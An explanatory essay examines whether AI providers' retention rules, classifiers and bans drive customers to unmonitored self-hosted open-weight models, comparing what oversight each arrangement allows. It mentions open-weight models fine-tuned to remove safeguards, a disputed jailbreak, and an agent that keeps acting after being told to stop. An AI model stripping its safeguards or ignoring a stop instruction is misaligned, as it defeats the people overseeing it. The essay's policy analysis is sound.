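# Do AI providers' safety policies push users toward unmonitored open-weight models?

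## Hosted models, open weights and the question of who can see their use

A large language model is a program that answers written requests, or prompts, by calculating with billions of numbers. The developer produces these numbers, called parameters or weights, by training the model on large amounts of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Most users have neither, so they send their prompts over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model for them and sets the terms of its use. The provider can keep records, refuse certain requests and close the accounts of customers who break its rules.

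Some developers keep their models' weights private, so people can use these closed models only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model by that fact alone. They consider the more familiar label "open source" wrong for most such models because the developers withhold the training data and methods.

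Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

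The rules that help a provider catch misuse also inconvenience lawful customers, some of whom may move to models that nobody monitors. If enough of them do, a rule meant to increase oversight could instead reduce safety visibility, meaning what someone other than the user can learn about a model's use and act on.

### Four ways to run a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs its model on its own machines. Customers send prompts through a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these logs may contain prompts and answers.

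Customers can also buy a closed model from a cloud reseller such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Who holds the records depends on the product. According to Anthropic's documentation page *API and data retention*, the cloud company is the data processor for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, and Anthropic's retention terms do not apply. They do apply on a second Amazon product, Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft analyses prompts and answers on its own platform for harmful content and patterns of misuse, though some customers may apply to have this modified. At a smaller reseller, DigitalOcean, Anthropic may still run its risk checks on Claude traffic. A company that switches from buying Claude from Anthropic to buying it from Amazon changes who holds its records, but its use is still visible to a provider.

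A third-party host runs open-weight models on its own machines and charges for their use, as the reseller does with closed models. The customer's experience barely changes. INNOQ (2026), a consultancy, describes an internal platform that gives its staff access to 22 models as an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them open-weight models on European hosts. Its programmers configure credentials for one provider and then work as before.

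Self-hosting, the fourth arrangement, means running a model on one's own hardware or on rented cloud machines (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). It is the only arrangement in which no model provider receives the requests. Its difficulty depends on the model. *Beyond Release*, the 2025 paper, estimated early that year that the graphics processors for Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open-weight models, cost at least $200,000, not counting servers and electricity, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer.

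Users who run a model on rented hardware still depend on a cloud company. Microsoft, for example, will deploy a model's weights to dedicated virtual machines that the customer then manages. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a cloud company could in theory address misuse on its machines by verifying customers' identities, scanning a subset of their activity, or looking for unusual patterns of computation. The paper adds that misuse probably would not stand out reliably in those patterns. When users own the hardware, no cloud company is in a position to take these steps, but they still rely on others for software. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes the model registries, file-conversion scripts and runtimes (the programs that load and run the weights) without which a downloaded model is useless. A registry can count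 downloads, but those counts reveal nothing about the prompts that users later enter.

| Arrangement | Models | Who receives the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Closed, or the developer's own open-weight models | The developer | OpenAI's API |
| Cloud reseller | Closed models, often with open-weight ones beside them | The cloud company, and in some cases the developer | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
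| Third-party host | Open-weight | The host | Together AI |
| Self-hosting | Open-weight | No model provider | A company's own servers |

Using an open-weight model is thus not the same as self-hosting one. Open-weight models appear in every row of the table. Mistral, a French developer that publishes weights, also sells access to models on its own service, and its *Zero data retention* sets out data terms for that service much as a closed provider would. Reported growth in the use of open-weight models could therefore consist entirely of customers whose prompts still pass through another company's machines.

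### Retention, classifiers and refusals

How much that other company can see depends partly on its contract. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider does not store prompts and answers once it has replied. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep material from a session for up to two years if its systems flag the session for violating its usage policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Automated checks continue under ZDR, but they cover each exchange separately, and the provider cannot compare exchanges over days or across accounts.

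At OpenAI, a customer needs prior approval for zero data retention (ZDR) and then takes on responsibility for its own users' conduct. At two well-known hosts of open-weight models, ZDR is the default. Together AI turns it on for new organisations, and Fireworks AI promises in *Zero Data Retention* not to log prompts or answers for open models unless the user opts in. Both companies keep metadata such as the number of tokens (word fragments) in a request. Such a host can see that an account exists and how heavily it is used, and could close it, but has no stored prompts to search if it becomes suspicious. Moving from a closed provider to a third-party host can therefore reduce visibility a lot, though the change can be slight for a customer who already had ZDR.

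A request can be checked and refused before anyone stores it. A safety classifier is an automated check that scores prompts or answers for signs of misuse and can block them. A refusal is the decision not to carry out a request, and it may come from a classifier or from the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. For instance, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked responses in high-risk areas of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed the request to an older model, according to Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails*.

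People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid both the refusals it learned in training and those imposed by a separate classifier. Casper and colleagues call such a classifier trivial for the user to disable. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The learned refusals come with the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove them.

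### Three reasons to leave

A provider can drive customers away by limiting what they may do with a model, changing how it handles their data, or removing access they rely on. The launch of Fable 5 produced examples of all three within about two weeks.

Beyond the classifiers, Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an open letter from that month, Andrew Ng recounts that Anthropic at first weakened the model's answers to such users without telling them, and that after protests it began to disclose the practice but did not end it. Anthropic also changed its data terms at the launch. From 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models to be stored for 30 days, even for organisations that had ZDR. Anthropic's stated reason is that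 some attacks show up only across many requests. It later offered many of these organisations a way back to ZDR.

Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to disable its strongest models over a disputed jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards). According to Ng, the Commerce Department had demanded a licence for use by any foreign national, and Anthropic responded by switching Fable 5 off for everyone.

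Who decided on the shutdown matters a good deal for judging safety policies, though it hardly mattered to customers abroad. Anthropic chose its retention rule and could drop it, but it carried out the shutdown under orders. A rule at one company makes its competitors more attractive, including the closed ones, while an export order casts doubt on every American provider and gives foreign customers a reason to want weights that nobody can switch off. Attributing customer departures after the shutdown to Anthropic's safety policy would therefore be a mistake.

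The effect of price is harder to separate from that of policy, because the two often change together. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions inside third-party tools. They could still use Claude if they paid by usage, at 10 to 50 times the effective cost according to the blog essay *Data Gravity*, so anyone who left then may have left because of the price. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic later addressed complaints about price and data retention in the same release, so a recovery in Claude's sales afterwards would not show which change had mattered.

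### From a restriction to a loss of visibility

A restriction reduces oversight only if some users leave the provider because of it, some of those who leave run open-weight models themselves, and someone thereby loses sight of activity they could previously see and act on. Fewer users remain at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000 customers and a new rule drives away 50. Of those, 30 go to another closed provider, 15 use open-weight models through a third-party host, and 5 host open-weight models themselves. The leaving share, the fraction of customers who go elsewhere because of the rule, is 5 percent. The self-hosting share, the fraction of leavers who run a model themselves, is 10 percent. In this example, 5 of the 1,000 customers have moved beyond any provider's view.

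Counting departed customers may be the wrong measure, though, because large companies often use several suppliers at once and may move only their most sensitive work. Under Anthropic's retention rule, a company can also split its use within one account, since Anthropic applies the setting to each workspace separately and leaves older models under the old terms. A count of departed customers would miss a company that had moved a third of its prompts elsewhere, and a count of prompts would give little indication of whether the ones that moved were those worth monitoring.

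Each step in the claim that safety policies push users toward unmonitored models needs its own evidence. A provider's announcement shows that a restriction exists and when it began. Showing that users left because of it requires data on their behaviour before and after, and some estimate of what they would have done anyway. Spending data can show a move to open-weight models, but usually not who runs them. A survey of companies with their own AI servers can show that, but many of those companies may have bought the servers to save money. The amount of visibility lost also depends on what the provider could see before, so more is lost when a customer with full logging leaves than when a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) does.

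### The case that restrictions backfire, and the case that few users leave

Ng argues that platforms succeed when developers regard them as stable partners, and that sudden rule changes at Anthropic made developers doubt every proprietary provider. He thinks the events of June 2026 are "significantly accelerating" the efforts of businesses and states to secure AI that no one else can terminate. His letter gives no figures for this, and he is concerned more with dependence than with oversight. Researchers such as Tse and colleagues address oversight, pointing out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its deployment, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to a source.

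There is also some evidence about why people choose to run models themselves. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, and found that its members valued privacy, reliability and freedom from what they saw as censorship. These concerns correspond well to hosted models' data terms, access and limits on use. But the posts end in January 2025, and the people who wrote them had mostly switched to local models already or were keen to, so the study cannot show how many ordinary customers would follow. Two other papers discuss a similar argument, but about restricting the release of weights rather than the terms on which a company sells a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) holds that such restrictions may undermine safety, and *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a related warning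 that they displace risk unless governments also act on hardware.

The second case starts from the effort of using open weights. They remove the provider's fee, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that users take on computing, engineering, maintenance and testing costs instead. Even the enthusiasts whom Lee and colleagues studied complained of a steep learning curve and weaker performance than closed systems offered. An unhappy customer can usually switch to a competitor with different terms, or stay and bargain, more easily. In August 2026, while Anthropic was insisting on 30-day retention, OpenAI previewed a system meant to preserve ZDR for its most advanced models, a contrast drawn in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes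 a revised scheme, developed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.

On this view, customers who switch do so mainly because of price and quality. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a finding from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models fluctuate with their relative price and capabilities. Restrictions could matter too, and the finding doesn't show which customers switch. If a bank takes its document summaries in-house, the provider can no longer see traffic that was almost certainly harmless. A fraud ring that does the same might be a single account among thousands, too few to show up in market shares, even though it is the account that monitoring was meant to catch.

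## What providers can observe, and what disappears when a customer self-hosts

A provider can block a single incriminating request with an automated check that stores no data. It needs records to connect that request with others from different accounts and find a fraud ring, and it needs a name to give the police a suspect. It can do none of this once a customer has moved to a model on its own machines.

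### Checks on a single request

The simplest check scores one prompt or answer on its own, so it still works under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic still enforces its usage policy under ZDR, according to *Covered Models*, a help page on its most capable models. When a check under ZDR finds a risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity.

The clearest count of what automated checks catch is for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires providers to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Hash matching compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, while a classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent NCMEC 15,079 reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and the classifier 2,018, and another 193 concerned dangers such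 as grooming and trafficking. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same period, up from the 75,027 that TechStory lists for the first half of 2025.

These figures count reports, not offenders. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it also files supplements to earlier reports. Better detection also raises the total. In August 2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, and by January 2026 it had added classifiers. Neither company's half-yearly figures include how many text requests its classifiers blocked, so there is less public evidence of what this layer stops than there is for any other, although lawful customers complain about it most.

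None of these checks applies to people who self-host a model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

### Patterns across requests and accounts

Other misuse looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the activity to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which were using Claude's answers to train their own models. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce. The discovery protected Anthropic's business at least as much as anyone's safety, but a provider would need to compare activity across accounts in the same way to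 find an extortion campaign spread over many of them.

That comparison requires stored prompts and answers, which is why Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system flags it, and Anthropic logs each access in a record that the reviewers cannot alter. When a customer buys one of these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company. If a campaign used Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon, each company could therefore hold only part of the record.

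Stored records can also show a model going wrong when the customer intended no harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Someone can recognise this failure only by seeing the sequence of events.

An honest customer's account can also carry an attacker's traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that stole AI access keys through a company's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, relays Anthropic's statement that such theft from business customers was hard to detect without the ability to monitor traffic. A bank may use a model only for harmless document summaries, but a thief could still use the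 bank's account for attacks. The three weeks of misuse are also evidence that providers can be slow to notice. If the bank ran its own model and an intruder took control of the server, only the bank's security staff could detect it.

Providers also use stored conversations to learn how people in general use a model. Anthropic introduced a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises conversations and groups the summaries by topic, and analysts see the groups instead of the text. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses the same method to study the kinds of work people bring to Claude. Such studies cannot include conversations that a provider never stores or anything that happens on a private server. As more use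 moves to private servers, published studies cover a smaller share of all AI use.

### Identity checks and bans

How well a ban works depends on how well the provider can identify the account holder. Anthropic has begun to ask some users to prove their identity. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved copy of the company's help page, describes a rollout for a few uses and lists preventing abuse as one purpose. Anthropic's half-yearly figures don't separately list what these checks catch. The company limits access to its Mythos models further, to approved partners only.

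OpenAI must approve business customers before they can use zero data retention (ZDR), so it knows more about who they are than about what they send. Approval is a weaker safeguard than reading logs because it cannot detect a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but it does screen out people who would not apply under their own organisation's name.

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts come from pages it published in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and from the July 2026 update.

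| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The total number of banned accounts rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but this does not show that misuse rose as much. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. From January 2026 its description also covered breaches of its terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. That change cannot explain the nearly eightfold jump in the latest half-year, because the wording stayed the same for that period. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, and it may have banned some accounts only because their users lived in countries where Claude is not permitted.

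Anthropic is also overturning a larger share of appealed bans, up from about 3 percent in the first half of 2025 to almost 11 percent in the first half of 2026. Only a small minority of banned users appeal, so the error rate for all bans could be higher or lower than either figure. A wrongly banned customer has a good reason to look for a model that nobody can take away, but these figures don't show where banned users went.

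Far fewer accounts are known in detail. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to assess thoroughly. It matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Security teams elsewhere can use a finding like that, but they can do almost nothing with the 11.4 million figure.

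### Threat reports and tips to the authorities

Providers publish selected cases. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage operator used Claude across an operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic could see the planning as well as the attacks because the operator put both into prompts. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

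Anthropic calls these cases notable rather than typical, so they don't show how common misuse is. They also don't show whether stricter models are safer. Only one case, which involved illicit copying, concerned the Fable or Mythos models, and Anthropic attributes their absence from the cyber operations to their safeguards. But those models were on sale for less than three months of the period, and nobody could use them for part of that time.

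AI providers both receive and share leads about misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI found a network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT for investment and romance scams, and sent further leads to other companies and the authorities. If the scammers had run a model themselves, WhatsApp would have had no model provider to tell.

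Governments also send providers legal demands for user data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for account data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves the provider with little content to hand over. When a company runs its own model, investigators can still serve it with a warrant, but they need to suspect the company already.

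OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case most directly relevant to migration. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then searched the public internet and found posts that matched the report, almost all of them ignored. The user's other documents described teams experimenting with locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

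The refusal did not stop the campaign, and OpenAI learned that only because the user came back to have the paperwork edited. This is one account, known mostly through the user's boasts to superiors. Still, OpenAI could see some of the work done elsewhere because the user had only partly left its service, and it would have seen none of that work if the user had left completely. Operators with access to local models do not always choose them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. OpenAI could not determine why they had preferred it to a Chinese model.

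### Patching or withdrawing a model

A provider can change a hosted model for every user at once, as the June 2026 shutdown showed. Anthropic said that suspending its models for everyone was the only way to comply with the government's order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Fable 5 later became generally available again.

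A third-party host can withdraw an open-weight model from its own service, but other hosts can keep offering it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches users only when they or their host install it.

### What third-party hosts record

Third-party hosts' terms differ, even where ZDR is the default. At Together AI, only an administrator can turn on prompt storage. Together uses stored prompts to improve its products, and its data terms do not mention searching them for misuse. It promises not to add hidden instructions or "censorship" to the models it hosts, so customers get the version the developer published. Developers such as DeepSeek receive none of the traffic when people use their models on Together's machines.

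For some models, Together forwards prompts to another provider, which handles them under its own policy. Organisations with ZDR cannot use these models. Together's terms of service, as excerpted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, make the customer responsible for ensuring that prompts and outputs comply with the agreement.

Fireworks AI keeps prompts for open models only in temporary memory, for the length of the request or for several minutes if the customer uses caching. However, its Response API, which lets a program continue an earlier conversation, stores complete conversations for 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. That matches the retention period for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, but Fireworks stores these conversations for the customer's convenience, and the customer can delete them at any time.

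DeepInfra normally logs a request's identifier, cost and settings. It also reserves the right to inspect and log a small portion of requests, which gives it somewhat more room to investigate than if it promised to log nothing. For large batches, its documentation allows encrypted storage until shortly after the results are returned. DeepInfra also resells Google and Anthropic models, and passes prompts for those models on to the two companies.

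A customer can also send requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one of several hosts. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* says that its router stores neither requests nor responses, and that it keeps technical logs without user data for up to 30 days. The page refers customers to each host's own policy for what that host stores. The router and the host both handle every prompt, but possibly neither has a copy an hour later.

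These terms govern storage, so a host could still run a classifier on live traffic. Usage figures could also reveal a surge in traffic, but a surge from a new product looks much like one from a spam operation.

The table sets the layers against five arrangements. It describes the usual case, and individual contracts differ.

| Layer | Standard hosted use | Hosted use under ZDR | Cloud reseller | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
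|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on single requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the cloud company, the developer or both | If the host runs them | If the company installs them |
| Correlation across requests and accounts | Yes, from stored prompts | From alerts and account data | Depends on the retention setting | Mostly from metadata | Only within the company, from its own logs |
| Identity | Account details, sometimes a verified identity | An approved organisation | The cloud company's customer records | Account details | The company knows its own staff |
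| Account bans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No provider account to close |
| Material for threat reports | Prompts, answers and links between accounts | Alerts, and what the customer agrees to share | Divided between cloud company and developer | Little by default | What victims and investigators find |
| Reports to authorities | Yes | Yes, with less content | Yes, often by the cloud company | If the host detects something | By the company itself, or after a warrant |
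| Population-level studies | Yes | No | If the cloud company conducts them | Usage totals | Download counts and surveys |
| Patching or withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | On that host only | No |

### The baseline problem

When a customer switches to self-hosting, the loss of visibility depends on what someone could see before and what anyone can see afterwards. If the company was on OpenAI's standard terms, OpenAI could search a month of its prompts, compare them with other accounts and open the suspicious ones. If the company had ZDR, OpenAI loses the live checks and the ability to close the account or withdraw the model, but it never had a searchable record to lose. Treating the two departures as equal losses therefore overstates the second.

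This weakens the argument that data-retention rules backfire. The businesses that object most to such a rule are those that already had zero data retention (ZDR), and providers lose the least visibility when these businesses leave. Customers on standard terms, whose prompts the provider already stored, lose nothing under the rule and have no new reason to leave.

When a business buys OpenAI models through the reseller DigitalOcean, OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) policy keeps the business's content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI then has no more stored text to search than it would for a direct customer with ZDR, even though the business may never have negotiated any privacy terms.

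ZDR customers are still partly visible to providers. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Anthropic may likewise withdraw its temporary ZDR arrangement for the Fable models in response to misuse. The provider normally sees little of what a ZDR customer does, but it can decide to see more when an alert gives it reason to. If the customer moves to its own servers, the provider loses that option as well, which could matter more than losing its routine visibility.

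How much visibility a provider loses when a customer leaves also depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a business with ZDR refuses a new 30-day retention rule and installs an open-weight model. Compared with the month before, the provider has lost a limited view of the business's traffic, but if the business would otherwise have accepted the rule, the provider has lost a month of searchable logs. A provider deciding whether to impose the rule should use the month before as the baseline for customers who leave, and count the logs of those who stay as a gain. If Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's similar system work, providers will see more of what ZDR customers do and will lose more visibility when one leaves.

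### What self-hosting can add, and for whom

A company that runs its own model can record more than any provider would. It can log every prompt for as long as it likes, link each one to a named employee, and compare them with door records, email and the employee's assigned project. A provider often sees only an API key that hundreds of staff share. A well-run internal system is probably better than a provider's monitoring at catching an employee who is preparing to steal customer data.

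All of that depends on the company choosing to look. Its security team and perhaps its auditors can see its logs, and a court can order it to produce them. Other companies can't see them, so if the same criminal group is working inside five firms that each host their own model, each firm sees only its own part of the activity and no one is in a position to put the parts together. A person running a model at home, or a criminal group with its own server, has no internal auditor.

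Open weights let outside researchers examine the model itself, test modified versions and publish what they find without a provider's permission. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the strongest then available. They also propose research into model provenance, which means tracing where a model came from and how people have altered it. Such work replaces some of what a provider knows about the model, but almost nothing of what it knows about users. It can reveal that a model has a dangerous weakness or that altered copies are spreading, but it can't identify who is currently exploiting the weakness.

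### Incident-reporting laws

The law could in principle restore some of the lost visibility by requiring self-hosting companies to report what goes wrong, but such requirements are patchy so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

Laws written specifically for advanced AI mainly regulate developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A business that only downloads and runs such a model is not a developer under that law. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and this duty does not pass to others who use the weights.

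The AI Act imposes more duties when a company uses AI for a purpose on its high-risk list, such as screening job applicants. Once those duties start to apply, a company that builds a screening tool on open weights and uses it under its own name can count as the tool's provider, which must report serious incidents. A company that uses someone else's tool must inform the supplier and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is much longer than OpenAI's usual 30 days, and the requirement applies no matter whose machines run the model. But most of what businesses do with language models, such as writing code and summarising documents, is not on the list.

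Older laws fill part of the gap because they apply whether or not AI is involved. Under the EU's data-protection law, a company must normally notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, whether the cause was a self-hosted model or a lost laptop. But the American duty to report child abuse material falls on companies that provide online services, so it may well not cover a firm running a model only for its own staff.

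Each of these duties begins when a company becomes aware of an incident. A provider's classifier can flag a customer that would rather not report one, but a company that self-hosts has to discover its own incident and report itself.

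## When a restriction would reduce oversight: a simple model

A customer has a reason to leave a provider when a new rule costs more to live with than to escape. Call the burden of the rule B. It includes refused requests, delays, legal reviews and the risk of letting another company store confidential text. Leaving has costs too. One is the switching cost S, which is everything the customer must spend or give up in order to move. The other is V, the value the customer loses by using the alternative, for example because its answers are worse. The customer leaves if

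B > S + V

The decision to leave depends on how long the customer expects the rule to last, because the burden and the lost value recur every month, while most of the switching cost comes at the start. Suppose a law firm would pay $3,000 a month to be rid of a 30-day retention rule, would lose $1,000 a month by using a weaker model, and would spend $40,000 to move. Leaving would gain it $2,000 a month, so it would recover the $40,000 after 20 months. If it expects the provider to drop the rule within a year, it should stay and complain.

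The firm can also choose where to go, and each destination has its own S and V. A rule that only one company imposes will probably send most leavers to another closed provider, where S and V are usually both low. Self-hosting is the better choice for customers who object to something every hosted service does, such as receiving their text, or who could self-host cheaply anyway.

Two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than equally capable closed ones. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running nine open-weight models with the prices of leading paid services. The hardware cost between $2,000 and $240,000, and a company would recover that in 0.3 to 69.3 months, depending on the model and the service it replaced.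 The real times are probably longer, because the calculation assumes that the machines are busy throughout office hours and leaves out staff and maintenance. Still, if an alternative saves a customer money overall, V is negative and the customer may have been about to leave anyway, so a new rule might change only when they leave.

Switching costs also grow with use. In the two-period model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company builds an application on one developer's model and learns to adapt that model more cheaply as people use the application. Some of what it learns doesn't carry over to a rival's model. A rule is therefore likely to drive away fewer established customers than newcomers, who have not yet learned much that they would lose by switching.

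### How many departures cancel the gain

Suppose a provider has N users and detects a serious problem, such as fraud or a stolen key, with a fraction d of them, making dN detections. It then introduces a rule that raises its detection rate among the users who stay by a proportion g, so g = 10 percent would raise a rate of 20 percent to 22 percent. A share L of the users leave because of the rule, and a share h of those leavers self-host. Assume that nobody detects problems among the self-hosters, and that the other leavers' new providers detect problems at the old rate, d.

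After the change there are three groups to count:

- N(1 − L) users stay, and the provider detects problems at the rate d(1 + g).
- NL(1 − h) users go to another service, which detects problems at the rate d.
- NLh users self-host, and nobody detects anything.

Adding these up gives dN[1 + g(1 − L) − Lh] detections. That is fewer than the original dN if Lh is greater than g(1 − L), or in other words if

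Lh / (1 − L) > g

The left side is the ratio of users who are no longer monitored to users who stay. If one user leaves for every ten who stay, the rule must improve detection among those ten by a tenth to keep oversight from falling.

The table shows three cases for a provider with 1,000 users that, before the rule, detects problems with 200 of them (20 percent). The values of L and h illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates of any real rule's effects.

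| Leaving share (L) | Self-hosting share (h) | Users who stay | Users who self-host | Detections lost | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 950 | 10 | 2 | About 1% |
| 40% | 50% | 600 | 200 | 40 | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 400 | 480 | 96 | 120% |

If 5 percent of users leave, almost any rule that improves detection among those who stay will increase total detection. If 60 percent leave, the provider would have to more than double its detection rate among the remaining users to make up for the loss. The required increase grows faster than the share of users who leave because each departure adds to the loss and leaves fewer users among whom better detection could offset it. If half of those who leave self-host, the detection rate among remaining users must rise by 5.6 percent when 10 percent of users leave and by 200 percent when 80 percent leave.

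The gain from a rule is also limited, because a provider cannot detect more than 100 percent of problems. A provider that already detects half of them can at most double its detection rate, so it could never reach a 120 percent gain. One that detects a fifth of them could gain up to 400 percent.

The assumption that nobody detects anything among self-hosters understates what companies with good security staff can detect, but Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". The formula also overstates the loss when the leavers were already harder to monitor than other users, such as customers with zero data retention (ZDR). If the provider detected problems among the leavers at only half the rate it did among those who stayed, the left side of the inequality halves.

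### Ordinary and harmful users

A provider that puts all its users into one calculation can get a badly wrong answer. For example, a provider might have 10,000 users, of whom 100 intend harm. A new rule drives away 200 ordinary users, of whom 20 self-host, and 50 harmful users, of whom 40 self-host. Overall, 250 users have left and 60 of them self-host, so the formula gives a break-even gain of 0.6 percent. Among the harmful users alone, 40 now self-host and 50 remain with the provider, so the gain needed is 80 percent. A rule that improved detection by 10 percent would look like a clear success but would reduce the number of harmful users caught.

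The pooled figure can also overstate the figure for harmful users. If 3,000 ordinary users leave and half of them self-host, but only two harmful users leave and one self-hosts, the pooled figure is about 21 percent, while the figure for harmful users is about 1 percent. Reports of a customer exodus would then be accurate but provide very little information about misuse. The provider would still lose some chances to detect stolen keys and malfunctioning agents through ordinary users' accounts, but that loss needs a separate calculation with its own values of d and g.

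An ordinary customer minds the inconvenience of an identity check whether or not the check catches anyone. For a fraudster, most of the burden is the chance of getting caught, so B rises with g, and the provider can't raise the detection rate without also raising the share of fraudsters who leave. Ideally, its rules would be hard for harmful users to detect and cause little inconvenience to everyone else.

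Harmful users also differ from one another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models sophisticated adversaries separately from opportunists, who act mainly when access is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. For an opportunist, S is high compared with what a scam might earn. S is lower for a state agency, which already has engineers and servers.

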